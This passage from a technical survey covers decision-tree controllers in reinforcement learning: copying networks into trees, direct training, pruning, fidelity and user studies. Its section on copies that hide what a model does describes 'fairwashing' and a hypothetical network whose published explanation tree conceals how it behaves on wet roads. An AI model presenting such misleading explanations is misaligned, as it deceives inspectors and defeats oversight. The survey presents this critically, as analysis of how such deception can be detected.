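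A larger test used a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft. From 100,000 recorded steps, the program grew a tree with 450 leaves, far too many to read from the top down. The researchers instead plotted the leaves on charts, ignoring the order of the splits. The charts showed that the spacecraft collected more reward when it landed from the left. From the right it took a wider route, and in flights simulated with the tree it sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground. A name like "wide approach from the right" is a claim about the network's behaviour, so it should be checked with new flights by the network. Flights simulated with the tree are weaker evidence because the tree's predictions of movement still contained clear errors.

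Names based on value can mislead, because value measures only what the designer chose to reward. In one version of the road task, the vehicle earned 10 points for hitting either wall and lost points for speed. Value was then highest where a crash was close, so calling the high-value regions "safe" would have been wrong.

### Leaves that contain formulas

The levels of a tree can also have different roles, with the splits identifying the situation and a formula in each leaf controlling the machine in that situation. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) train trees of this kind directly on the task. Every split starts with weights for all features. In each training step, the program keeps only the feature with the largest weight and makes a hard yes-or-no choice, but it calculates the weight adjustments from a softer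 version of the split. The formulas in the leaves can use a limited number of features.

The hard choices during training matter for reading the tree as a hierarchy. Earlier methods trained a soft tree, which has weighted splits like the one Tambwekar and colleagues used, and simplified it afterwards. On the spacecraft task, a soft tree with eight leaves earned an average return of 226, but the simplified version earned −452. The simplified tree crashes, so reading it would not explain how the soft tree had learned to land.

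The number of features in each formula affects how well the spacecraft lands:

| Features per formula | Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed action) | 32 | 192 |
| 1 | 8 | 190 |
| 2 | 8 | 258 |
| 3 | 8 | 276 |
| All 8 | 8 | 301 |

A neural network with 68,610 parameters achieved a return of 299. A tree with one feature per formula needs only a quarter as many leaves as a tree of fixed actions to achieve about the same return. Larger formulas increase the return but take longer to understand. In a simulation of traffic on a multi-lane ring road, however, formulas with two features did better than formulas with all the features.

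Paleja and colleagues put one path of a one-feature tree into words. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, then the main engine's setting is 2.1 times the angle plus 0.2, and the side engines' setting is 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. Naming the first region "in flight" could be wrong, because the test covers only the left leg and the right one may already be on the ground. The name "corrects the tilt" would describe only part of what the leaf does, since its formula sets the side engines to −0.5 even when the angle is 0 and there is no tilt to correct.

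A name for such a leaf has to be true of its formula across the whole region. In the earlier braking tree with formulas, "hard braking" and "gentle braking" don't fit the near and far leaves. The near leaf brakes harder at any given closing speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, but the far leaf at a high closing speed can brake harder than the near leaf at a low one. At 10 metres per second the far leaf brakes at 0.3 × 10 = 3, while at 1 metre per second the near leaf brakes at only 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

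### General and specific modes in image networks

The methods described so far start at the root and split downward. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) instead started at the leaves and merged upward to explain neural networks that recognise animals in photographs. These networks are not controllers, but the paper is an unusually clear attempt to build a hierarchy of reasons and measure whether it is true.

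The researchers first trained each network so that each filter, a component that responds to patterns in an image, would respond to one part of the animal. They then labelled the filters with part names such as "forehead" or "tail", either by hand or by choosing the nearest marked part. For each photograph, they calculated how much weight the network gave each filter. Every photograph of the animal began as a leaf with its own weights. The program repeatedly merged two of the nodes directly below the root, choosing pairs whose merger did little harm to the tree's ability to recognise the animal. A merged node has the typical weights of its photographs and drops filters that contribute little. The finished tree has about four or five general modes at the top and thousands of specific cases underneath.

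The general descriptions at the top of the tree, which people would most like to read, were the least faithful to the network. Zhang and colleagues compared the filter contributions at each node with the network's own, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Just below the root, the match was between 0.21 and 0.47, depending on the network and the photographs. It improved further down and reached 1.00 at the leaves, but only because each leaf is a copy of the network's weights for one photograph.

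The general modes were more accurate about whole parts than about individual filters. To find the true contribution of a part, the researchers removed its filters and measured how much the network's score changed. For birds, the general modes were off by an average of 1.3% of the score. A statement like "the forehead contributed little here" can therefore be nearly right even when the breakdown by filter is poor. This is probably because errors partly cancel when many filters represent the same part. Such a statement also depends on the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that a filter may respond to the wrong thing in difficult images.

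A reader can't use this tree in place of the network. The program chooses the next node on a path by comparing the nodes' weights with the network's weights for that photograph, so it has to run the network first. Unlike a path in Tree A, the path here summarizes a computation that has already happened.

Names for robot behaviour are harder to check because nobody has labelled the parts of a strategy in advance. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, record how strongly each neuron in a small network responds while the robot works. For each neuron, they fit a tree that predicts the response from the robot's state, and they treat each path in the tree as a strategy, such as a phase of walking. They use these strategies as a substitute for known ones and measure whether each neuron specialises in just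 one.

A high score shows that a neuron's responses match one path closely, but not that "walking" is the right name for that path, since the path came from the same neuron's responses. To check the name, Wang and colleagues would need a separate record of when the robot was walking, for example from people who watched it without seeing the tree.

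## Trees copied from neural networks and trees trained directly

Most tree controllers can work without the network they describe, unlike the tree that Zhang and colleagues built for animal photographs. An engineer can install the finished tree in the machine and delete the network, or leave the network in control and use the tree only to tell people what the network does. Retracing the splits shows how a decision was made only if the tree is in control.

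### Replacing a network or explaining it

Suppose a neural network has learned to drive the car in the braking example, and a program fits Tree A to the network's actions. The network is called the teacher and the tree is called the student. Fidelity is the share of states in which they choose the same action. At (8, −4), where the car ahead is pulling away, the network holds the car's speed but Tree A brakes.

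If the engineers install Tree A, this disagreement doesn't affect the explanation. The car brakes, and the path "the gap is under 10" accurately describes the steps that led to braking. This is true however poorly Tree A copies the network, and whether it drives better or worse than the network, because Tree A controls the car.

If the network stays in control, the car holds its speed while the tree's path ends in "brake", so the explanation gets even the action wrong. Fidelity therefore matters when a tree is used to explain the network, but even perfect fidelity isn't enough, because two trees can match the same network and have paths as different as those of Trees A and B.

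Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fit trees to explain networks that play Atari games. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, they find one state for each pair of actions, 36 in total, where the network is close to switching between the two. They label each state with the action the network takes there. In one path of the resulting tree, the agent takes action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. Anyone can retrace this path, but the tree is fitted to only 36 labelled states, very few for a game with so many possible screens.

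### How VIPER copies a network

The simplest way to copy a network is to record the states it encounters and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to those records. However, the records contain only states that the network reaches. If a tree driving a car brakes slightly later than the network did, it may end up 2 metres behind another car, a position the network was never in, so the records contain no example of what to do there.

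A method called DAgger solves this by letting the student drive. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the agent collects states by following its own current controller, and the expert supplies the right action for each. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), adapts DAgger to trees. Its developers wanted controllers that a solver could check. The method works like this:

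1. Run the teacher, record the states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Label those states with the teacher's actions and add them to the records.
4. Draw a new training set in which costly states appear more often, and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the tree with the best return.

In step 4, the cost of a state is the difference between the best and the worst action there. The teacher has to supply an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The weight of the state is then

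$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the teacher estimates that a car which is far away but closing fast will collect a reward of 10 if it brakes and 2 if it holds its speed. The weight is the difference, 8. On an open road the estimates might be 9 and 10, giving a weight of only 1, because braking there only wastes a little time. The program then uses its limited number of splits mainly for the states in which a mistake would lose the most reward.

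The estimates usually come from a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns $Q$ and picks the action with the highest value. VIPER therefore depends on a DQN being able to learn the task. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) raises a more general objection to copying. A tree fitted to a network can be arbitrarily worse than the network, and it can also be large because it reproduces details the task doesn't require.

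### What a high fidelity score leaves out

Fidelity is an average over recorded states, so it depends on which states are common. In the log of 1,000 steps from the previous section, the car braked in 180. A student that never brakes would agree with the teacher in 82% of the steps. A tree with the single split "is the gap under 10?" would agree in 94%, but it would be wrong in all 60 steps where the car was far away and closing fast.

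VIPER's weights make such failures more visible. If every step that requires braking has weight 8 and every other step has weight 1, the one-split tree's weighted agreement falls to 79%, and that of the student that never brakes falls to 36%.

Even a score of 99% can be misleading, because a controller acts many times in one run. If each step has a 1% chance of a disagreement and the errors are independent, the chance of a run of 200 steps without any disagreement is

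$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

So in about 87% of runs, the student takes at least one action that the teacher would not have taken. If the first disagreement ended the run, as a crash would, the student would complete an average of 86 of the 200 steps. At 99.9% fidelity, 18% of runs would include a disagreement.

Errors in a real controller are rarely independent and tend to cluster in the same region, so more runs may be free of disagreements than this calculation suggests, while the others have many. A disagreement may be harmless because both actions are equally good, or it may lead to states that the student wasn't trained on. The per-step score doesn't distinguish these cases, so anyone who plans to install the student has to measure its return.

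### Students that do worse or better than their teachers

Ringer and Tokic measured the return of both on ten tasks. They used trained networks from a public collection to generate states and actions, then fitted trees with at most 1,024 leaves to this data. The table shows the average return on five of the tasks.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
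| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |

The trees did much worse on the two robots that run and walk. Ringer and Tokic think that 1,024 leaves were probably too few for these tasks. The tree's return on Walker2d also varied by about 1,061 points around its average, compared with 401 for the network, so many of its runs were much poorer than the average suggests.

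On LunarLander the tree did better than the network it copied. Ringer and Tokic suggest, without testing it, that the network had overfitted and the simpler copy generalised better. An engineer who needs a controller would choose the tree, but using it to explain the network would mean describing landings that the network does not manage. Equal returns, as in Swimmer, don't show that a tree makes the same decisions as its network either, because two controllers can earn the same reward with different actions.

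### Pruning a copied tree

A program allowed to use 1,024 leaves tends to use more than necessary. Ringer and Tokic report that the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task required, but the MountainCar tree stopped at 340 leaves even when they allowed 2,048. They then pruned the trees by replacing branches with leaves.

Merging two leaves that have the same action, as in a hierarchical reading, doesn't change the tree's actions, but every other kind of pruning can. The simplest method cuts everything below a chosen depth and gives each new leaf the most common action among the recorded states that reach it. Another method turns a node into a leaf when nearly all its states have the same action.

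The third method counts how often runs of the tree visit each node and removes the least visited ones. As Ringer and Tokic acknowledge, some of these nodes are crucial for a high return. An emergency branch may be one of them. The program therefore runs the pruned tree after each cut and accepts the cut only if the return stays above

$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{previous}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big),$$

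where $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed in one step, $\Phi$ is an absolute floor and $\Gamma$ is the original return minus $\Delta$. Suppose the original tree earns 200, the allowed loss is 10 and the floor is 120. A tree that has already fallen to 160 may fall to 150 with the next cut. If a cut happens to raise the return to 230, the next tree still needs only 190, because otherwise one lucky result would block all further pruning. When the program rejects a group of cuts, it splits the group in half and tries again, until it has isolated the nodes that the tree can't do without.

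In most tasks the return fell slowly at first and then collapsed beyond a certain point. For a version of LunarLander in which the engines have continuous settings, the decline was less regular:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 769 | 230.6 | 88% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |

The tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 121, and removing a single leaf from it lowered its average return by 38 points. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the return varied by 90 to 160 points around the averages. Ringer and Tokic conclude that pruning with return checks worked better in most of the environments.

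They also record each cut and the return after it, and regard this record as an advantage over training a small tree directly. An engineer could use it to see which branch the program removed just before the return collapsed. But each accepted cut that changes an action produces a new controller, so the path in the 32-leaf tree explains only that tree's decision and is not evidence of what the larger tree or the network would have done.

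### Converting a network exactly

Some networks can be converted into trees that always agree with them. This works for networks whose units calculate a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Whether the sum is positive is a yes-or-no question, and once it is answered for every unit, the rest of the network is a linear formula.

Take a network for the braking example with two units:

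$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 10 - d), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\ c - 5).$$

The car brakes if $u_1 + u_2$ is above 0. At (8, 6) the units give 2 and 1, so it brakes. A program converts the network to a tree by making a split for each unit. If it starts with $u_1$, the root is "is *d* under 10?" and the split below it, for $u_2$, is "is *c* over 5?". After merging the leaves that share an action, the program gets Tree A. If it starts with $u_2$, it gets Tree B.

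Both conversions reproduce the network's rule exactly, but not all of its steps. The conversion program sets the order of the splits, since the network calculates both units in every state and has no order to copy. Tree A's path at (8, 6) leaves out the closing speed because the program no longer needs it, although the network used it to calculate $u_2$.

The larger problem is the size of the tree. The small network from the section on interpretability has two features, two layers of four units, two outputs and 42 parameters. Each unit in its first layer divides the chart of the two features with a straight line, and four lines can create up to 11 regions. The four units in the second layer can divide each of these with four more lines, giving up to 121 regions. Comparing the two outputs can divide each region once more. A tree can therefore need up to 242 leaves and 241 oblique splits to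 reproduce the network's decisions.

If a network has two layers of 64 units, a path in the tree copied from it can contain 128 weighted sums before the comparison of the outputs. Vos and Verwer (2024) trained networks of this size for comparison in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, but the units in those networks use a smooth curve instead of a cut-off at 0. The boundaries between actions can then be curved, and a finite tree of weighted sums can only approximate a curve.

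Vos and Verwer also write that dtControl, the program from the first section that converts tables of state-action pairs exactly into trees, usually produces trees too large to interpret. It could build a three-split tree for the heating controller only because it could choose among several permitted actions. It has no such choice when it converts a network that always picks one action.

### Copies that hide what a model does

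When an exact conversion would produce too large a tree, a company has to explain its network with an approximate copy. Many copies usually match the network about equally well, so the company can pick the one that looks best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to do this systematically. They took models that made unfair predictions about income and reoffending, and searched for short lists of rules that agreed closely with a model but appeared much fairer than it was. Fairwashing is their term for using such explanations to give a false impression that a model respects ethical values.

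Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote explanations that matched its decisions well but mentioned neither. Participants with legal training were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations. Such explanations can match the decisions because other features, such as where someone lives, can be so closely related to race or gender that a rule can use them instead.

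These studies concern classifiers, but the same thing could happen with a controller. Suppose a network chooses the same action as Tree A in 990 of 1,000 recorded steps. In the other ten, the road is wet, and the network holds its speed at short gaps because it learned that braking on a wet road reduces its reward. The network's maker publishes Tree A as the explanation, with a fidelity of 99%. Every path in the tree is short and sensible, but none tests whether the road is wet. An inspector who samples 50 steps at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no disagreement between the two.

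Weighting the states by how serious a mistake would be in each would help only if the estimates of seriousness are right, and here they come from the same network that undervalues braking in the rain. The inspector would do better to choose the test states independently of the network, for example by driving on wet roads.

If the published tree is also the program that controls the car, its maker can't hide the behaviour in this way. A tree that doesn't test for rain or anything related to it can't act differently in the rain. The inspector then has to confirm that the car runs this tree. The maker can still mislead to some extent by choosing between equivalent trees with different paths.

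### Why hard splits are difficult to train

Training the tree directly on the task removes the need for a teacher, so there is no question of whether the tree copies it faithfully. But the usual training method for networks doesn't work on trees. That method works out how the return would respond to a tiny change in each number in the network, then moves each number in the direction that improves the return. The size and direction of the response is called the gradient.

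In Tree A, raising the first threshold from 10 to 10.01 metres changes nothing if no recorded gap lies between the two values. The gradient is then 0, so it gives no direction for moving the threshold. When the threshold passes a recorded gap, the action for that gap jumps from holding speed to braking, and the gradient does not exist at that point. Choosing the feature with gradients is harder still, because there is nothing halfway between testing the gap and testing the closing speed.

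A soft tree removes the jumps. Each split sends a state down both branches with different weights, for instance

$$w_{\text{near}}(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-10)/2}}.$$

A gap of 9 metres counts as 62% near and 38% far. If the near leaf brakes with probability 0.6 and the far leaf with probability 0.1, the soft tree brakes at 9 metres with probability 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.41. It therefore holds its speed if it takes the more likely action. Every number in the calculation now has a useful gradient.

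Engineers who want a path to retrace can harden the tree so that each state follows only one branch, but this can change the tree's decisions. At 9 metres the hard tree uses only the near leaf and brakes. The soft tree would not have braked until the gap fell below 7.2 metres, so hardening has moved the effective threshold by almost 3 metres. A soft split can also mix several features, and hardening usually keeps just one.

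In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) measured the loss from both hardening and copying. The table gives average returns over 25 test runs.

| Controller | CartPole | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 241 | −191 |
| Tree copied from the network, depth up to 8 | 476 | −150 | −854 |
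| Soft tree | 500 | −124 | −310 |
| The same soft tree after hardening | 128 | −221 | −1,343 |
| Hard tree trained directly (SYMPOL) | 500 | −57 | −323 |

On CartPole, hardening turned a perfect soft tree into one that soon drops the pole. Paleja and colleagues found a similar drop in performance in the spacecraft task described earlier. The copied tree also failed at landing, although Ringer and Tokic successfully copied a network for the same task. Their tree could have 1,024 leaves, while the failed tree could have at most 256, and the two trees were copied from different networks, so this failure doesn't prove that copying fails in general.

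### Hard trees trained with gradients

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard throughout training. Like Paleja and colleagues' program, it makes hard choices when the controller acts but calculates gradients from a smooth version of each split. For a threshold of 10 and a gap of 12, the smooth value is $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. SYMPOL rounds this to 1 to choose the branch, but uses the slope of the curve at that point to adjust the threshold. It treats the choice of feature the same way. The gradient is therefore somewhat wrong, but the tree that earns the reward during training is the one people later read.

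A change near the root can send most states down new paths, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL counters this by collecting more steps before each adjustment as training goes on. Its trees could have up to 255 nodes but averaged about 50 after the program removed parts that made no difference. The copied trees in the table averaged 292 nodes.

SYMPOL had the best return of the hard trees on LunarLander, but its −57 was far below the network's 241. It did better in grid worlds, where the features are categories such as "lava ahead", and in one of these it scored 0.95 to the network's 0.76. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that single-feature splits suit such tasks better than tasks governed by physics.

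The SYMPOL paper also argues that training a tree directly guarantees that people interpret the real controller, whereas with a copied tree this is uncertain because copying loses information. That concern is right if the network stays in control. If the copied tree takes over, the lost information lowers its return, but its paths show how it decides as faithfully as a SYMPOL tree's paths do.

DTPO, by Vos and Verwer, gets around the missing gradient differently. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and runs this controller for 10,000 steps. For each step, it estimates how much better or worse the action turned out than expected, and uses this to set a new target probability for the action. If braking worked well in a state, its target might rise from 50% to 60%. DTPO then fits a new tree to the targets from scratch with a standard tree-building method,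 and replaces the old tree only if the new one is better. It repeats this up to 1,500 times. At the end, it assigns each leaf its most probable action.

DTPO rebuilds the tree each time, so it can replace a bad root, unlike methods that only add splits. But rebuilding also discards whatever the latest 10,000 steps don't contain. Rounding the leaves at the end could change the controller, as hardening does, so the program tests a rounded version every ten rounds and returns the best one tested.

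Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER in 17 environments, with at most 16 leaves per tree. They also trained a DQN, the kind of network that VIPER copies, and a network using PPO, the method on which DTPO is based.

| Task | VIPER tree | DQN network | DTPO tree | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in a 3D grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 | 53.20 |
| Large frozen lake | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
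| Pendulum (two actions) | −207 | −154 | −628 | −149 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

In the 3D grid, VIPER had no useful policy to copy because the DQN had failed to learn one. On the frozen lake, a maze with slippery ground, both the DQN and its copy did well. The choice between copying and direct training therefore depends partly on which kind of learning suits the task. Pendulum is an exception, because the PPO network did well there but DTPO did not.

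Both SYMPOL and DTPO use a neural network during training to estimate how much reward to expect from each state. Engineers can delete the network afterwards because no path through the tree depends on it. But its estimates, which nobody can read, are part of the reason a threshold is, say, 10 metres and not 12.

### Searching for the best tree

If engineers have a complete model of the task, with every state and the probability of every transition, a solver can search for the best tree without gradients. Xiong and colleagues do this in SPOT, which calculates the value of each state under the current tree, holds these values fixed, and searches for the tree that chooses the best next actions according to them. It then recalculates the values for the new tree and repeats the search.

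The search for each new tree uses branch and bound. The program divides the possible trees into groups and calculates an upper limit on the results of the trees in each group. To get this limit quickly, it uses the best tree in the group for each state separately, although a real controller must use the same tree for every state. If the limit is below the result of a tree it has already found, the program can discard the whole group without examining its members.

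Each completed search in SPOT finds the best tree for the fixed values, but the whole procedure is proven to reach the optimum only if a tree of the allowed size can match the best controller of any kind and every state has a positive weight. A tree with eight leaves often can't match that controller. In the experiments, Xiong and colleagues also stopped each search after at most five minutes and kept the best tree found by then.

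The paper compares SPOT with OMDT, an earlier program that gives the whole problem to a solver at once. Both had an hour to find trees of depth three for nine tasks with between 256 and 7,958 states. SPOT found the better tree in five tasks and OMDT in four. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it reached a return of 0.64 on a task called firewire, compared with 0.05 for OMDT after an hour. On a task in which a tiger chases an antelope, this combination reached 0.65, compared with 0.81 for OMDT. The combination did worse than OMDT in three of the nine tasks, although the paper claims that it consistently outperforms OMDT.

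### Learning which tests to make

Iterative bounding, the method of Topin and colleagues, turns building a tree into a reinforcement learning task. The agent starts each decision with only the possible range of each feature, not its measured value. It can then either act or run a test, which incurs a small penalty.

In the braking example, the agent might start with a range of 0 to 100 metres for the gap and −20 to 20 for the closing speed. It tests whether the gap is under 10. It isn't, so the gap's range narrows to 10 to 100. The agent then tests whether the closing speed is over 5. It is, so the agent brakes. The car then moves, and the ranges return to their starting values for the next decision.

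A neural network can learn this task because its only input when it chooses is the current set of ranges. To write out the tree, a program gives the network the starting ranges. If the network chooses a test, that test becomes the root, and the program repeats this step for each possible answer until every branch ends in an action. The finished tree reproduces the network's choices exactly, and here even the order of the tests comes from the network. The penalty encourages short paths.

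*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) explains why the method is hard to use in practice. At the start of each decision, all states look the same to the agent, whereas standard learning methods assume that it can tell them apart. A car about to crash and a car on an empty road both begin with the same ranges, so the value of a test is an average over all the states the car may be in. That average changes whenever the agent changes its behaviour elsewhere.

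One experiment used a grid of four cells with the goal in the bottom right corner. A tree with one split solves it by going right from the left column and down from the right column. Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, found the best tree in only 3% of runs. When the agent could see its true position, the same method found the best controller in 50% of runs, even if the agent could also make tests. Hiding the state, rather than the extra actions, therefore caused the difficulty. The agent consistently learned the right trees in tasks where the next state doesn't depend on the action, such as sorting examples into classes.

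Kohler and colleagues also tried to reproduce Topin and colleagues' experiment with CartPole, using trees of depth two and a maximum return of 200. The best trees from iterative bounding earned 175 and 160, but the most common ones earned about 10 because they repeated one action or one test forever. A typical copied tree earned 185, and the best VIPER tree earned 200. Topin and colleagues don't say how they limited the depth of their trees, so the two experiments may differ in ways that matter. Vos and Verwer had dismissed iterative bounding, arguing that it requires a complete model of the task. Kohler and colleagues reply that this is a misunderstanding, since the agent can learn from experience alone.

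The grid also shows how copying can miss a good small tree. Once the agent is at the goal, all actions are equally good, and a teacher may go left there. The student then has to copy three actions (right, down and left) with a tree that has only two leaves. If the tree goes left everywhere in the right column, it matches the teacher at the goal but never gets there from the top right cell. VIPER almost always found the best tree when the teacher chose at random between equally good actions, but did so much less often when the teacher always took the first action on its list, even though that teacher was just as good.

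Despite this example, Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on copying, or on direct training of trees whose shape they fix in advance.

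## What people can do with a tree in front of them

Copying and direct training should both produce a tree that people can read, but some tasks take more than reading the tree. Given Tree A and the state (15, 6), a person needs only two comparisons to predict that the car will brake. To notice that a threshold is wrong, they also need some knowledge of driving. To judge whether the car is safe, they have to consider every possible run from every starting state.

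### Predicting the next action

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three controllers for CartPole, the pole-balancing task: a tree, a rule list and a neural network. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action, so Trees A and B are both rule lists. For each controller, participants worked out which action it would take in five states, then rated how understandable and usable it was.

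The 15 participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with both. The speed difference was also consistent across people. The statistic used to compare times was 26, out of a maximum of 30 that would occur only if the three controllers had the same order of speed for everyone.

The researchers had simplified the network in this comparison, reducing its weights to two values to spare participants most of the arithmetic. When they showed participants the original network after the experiment, participants consistently said they would have given up on it, even though it was only a set of weighted sums with no hidden layer. This supports the earlier objection to using program running time as a measure of human effort.

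The experiment provides less evidence about larger trees or accuracy. The paper's best CartPole trees had only two leaves, so participants probably had very little to trace. The analysis covers ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct, so it would not identify participants who were fast but wrong.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, measured accuracy with 231 people from a crowdsourcing site. Their controller steered a simulated car on a three-lane highway using a complete tree of depth three, with seven splits and eight leaves. Each participant received the same rule in one of four forms: a tree diagram, a paragraph produced from a template, a simplified and indented text, or a short program of if-else statements.

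Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five answers such as "move right and speed up". Afterwards they repeated the predictions with the explanation in front of them. People with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with the template text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text.

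The researchers also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}},$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and $c$ runs from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident". Suppose someone is moderately confident (0.6) in all four first predictions and gets two right, which adds up to 0. With the explanation, the same person is very confident (0.8) and gets three right, which adds up to 1.6. The score is then 1.6, on a scale from −8 to 8. Compared with the simplified text, the tree raised the score by 2.5 points and the program by 1.4.

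No group repeated the predictions without an explanation, so practice may account for part of the improvement within each group. It can't easily account for the differences between the groups, because everyone had the same practice.

### What people preferred

Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree, although they predicted what the car would do less accurately with it. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a trade-off between preference and performance. Their detailed results suggest a narrower conflict, since they asked about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust, but describe a significant advantage for text over the tree only in usefulness. People rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program, and the form of the explanation had no significant effect on trust.

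Even so, a company that asked customers which explanation was most useful could end up choosing the simplified text. Its customers would then be worse at predicting what the car is about to do.

The simplified text did better relative to the tree among people with little computing experience than among people with more, by an estimated 2.2 points of the score. This is a difference in the gap between the two forms, so it doesn't show whether inexperienced people did better with the text than with the tree. The texts' advantage over the program in perceived usefulness was also smaller among people with more experience.

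The tree's overall advantage can't have come from programmers alone. Of the 231 participants, 46, or a fifth, reported any computing experience. Even if the tree had improved all four predictions for each of them and none for anyone else, the average gain would have been only 0.8 predictions per person, assuming the four groups had similar shares of experienced people.

Half of the opening videos ended with the car reaching a finish line and half with a crash. People who saw a crash viewed the system less favorably but predicted its actions about as well as the others.

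### Reading a tree during a shared task

In those experiments, people only had to read and predict. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied people who share a task with a machine. In the video game Minecraft, a person and a software agent had to build a house from 89 objects. Both could collect materials, but only the person could build.

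The agent used two hand-written trees, each with four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's action. People built different parts of the house in each of the game's five phases. The second tree changed from one phase to the next, so a reader had to keep track of the changes.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched three ten-minute games. In one they had no explanation, in another a short phrase taken from the leaf the agent had reached, and in the third both trees with the current path highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers blanked out the screen and asked questions at three levels:

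- What is happening now?
- Which features does the agent use to decide?
- What will it do next, what would it do if the situation were different, and what would have to change for it to do something more helpful?

Explanations made no significant difference at the first level, since participants could already see both players' screens. They helped at the higher levels, which include the forward and counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed.

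A second experiment measured how well people worked with the agent. Explanations helped novices, but more complex explanations could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues conclude that experts lost more by paying attention to the explanation than they gained from understanding the agent better. A tree that people can use to answer questions about a controller can therefore still be a poor thing to show them while they are busy. It may be better to show a driver Tree A before a journey than in traffic.

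It also matters whether people see the whole tree or just one path. Participants in all three of these studies could see whole trees, but in the search-and-rescue experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people received descriptions based on one path. The language model's description had a much larger advantage over a template version of the path than over no explanation, which implies that people predicted worse with the template than with no explanation. Retracing one decision may not prepare people well to predict the next one, because the next state can lead to a leaf that isn't on the path.

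### Finding a fault

Tambwekar and Gombolay want explanations to support "explanatory debugging", in which people understand a system well enough to find and correct its faults, but they measured prediction. A reader might predict every action of Tree A without noticing that it is wrong to brake at (8, −4), where the car ahead is already pulling away. To find that fault, the reader needs an idea of what the tree should do as well as knowledge of what it does.

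Ashok and colleagues found a fault in a cruise-control model by reading a small tree that made the car slow down on an open road. This is a single case rather than an experiment. The readers were experts who had built the tree themselves, and nobody counted the faults that readers of similar trees missed.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), people practised something close to fault-finding, though without trees. They learned how two robots behave in grid worlds, one of them a taxi that must deliver a package and is penalised for driving through mud. Some participants saw the robot make a wrong move and had to correct it to match the real controller. The findings suggest that seeing such errors and explaining their reasoning helped people remember the controller for longer.

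The same exercise would be easy to set with trees. An instructor could change the first threshold in Tree A from 10 metres to 1 metre and ask readers what is wrong. Unlike reading times or predictions, the share of readers who notice the error would measure fault-finding directly.

### Judging whether every run is safe

Approving a controller is harder than predicting one action, because a single bad run makes the approval wrong. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this kind of task with 62 people. The task used a grid version of capture the flag, in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who stand still. Participants saw the starting positions and a set of constraints on blue's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win. They could answer "yes", "no, because no plan can meet the constraints"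 or "no, because blue could lose".

The constraints were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An invented constraint for the braking example would be "eventually, within ten seconds, the closing speed is 0". A car that hits the one ahead and stops against it meets this constraint, but a reader who pictures a gentle stop might accept it as a guarantee of safety.

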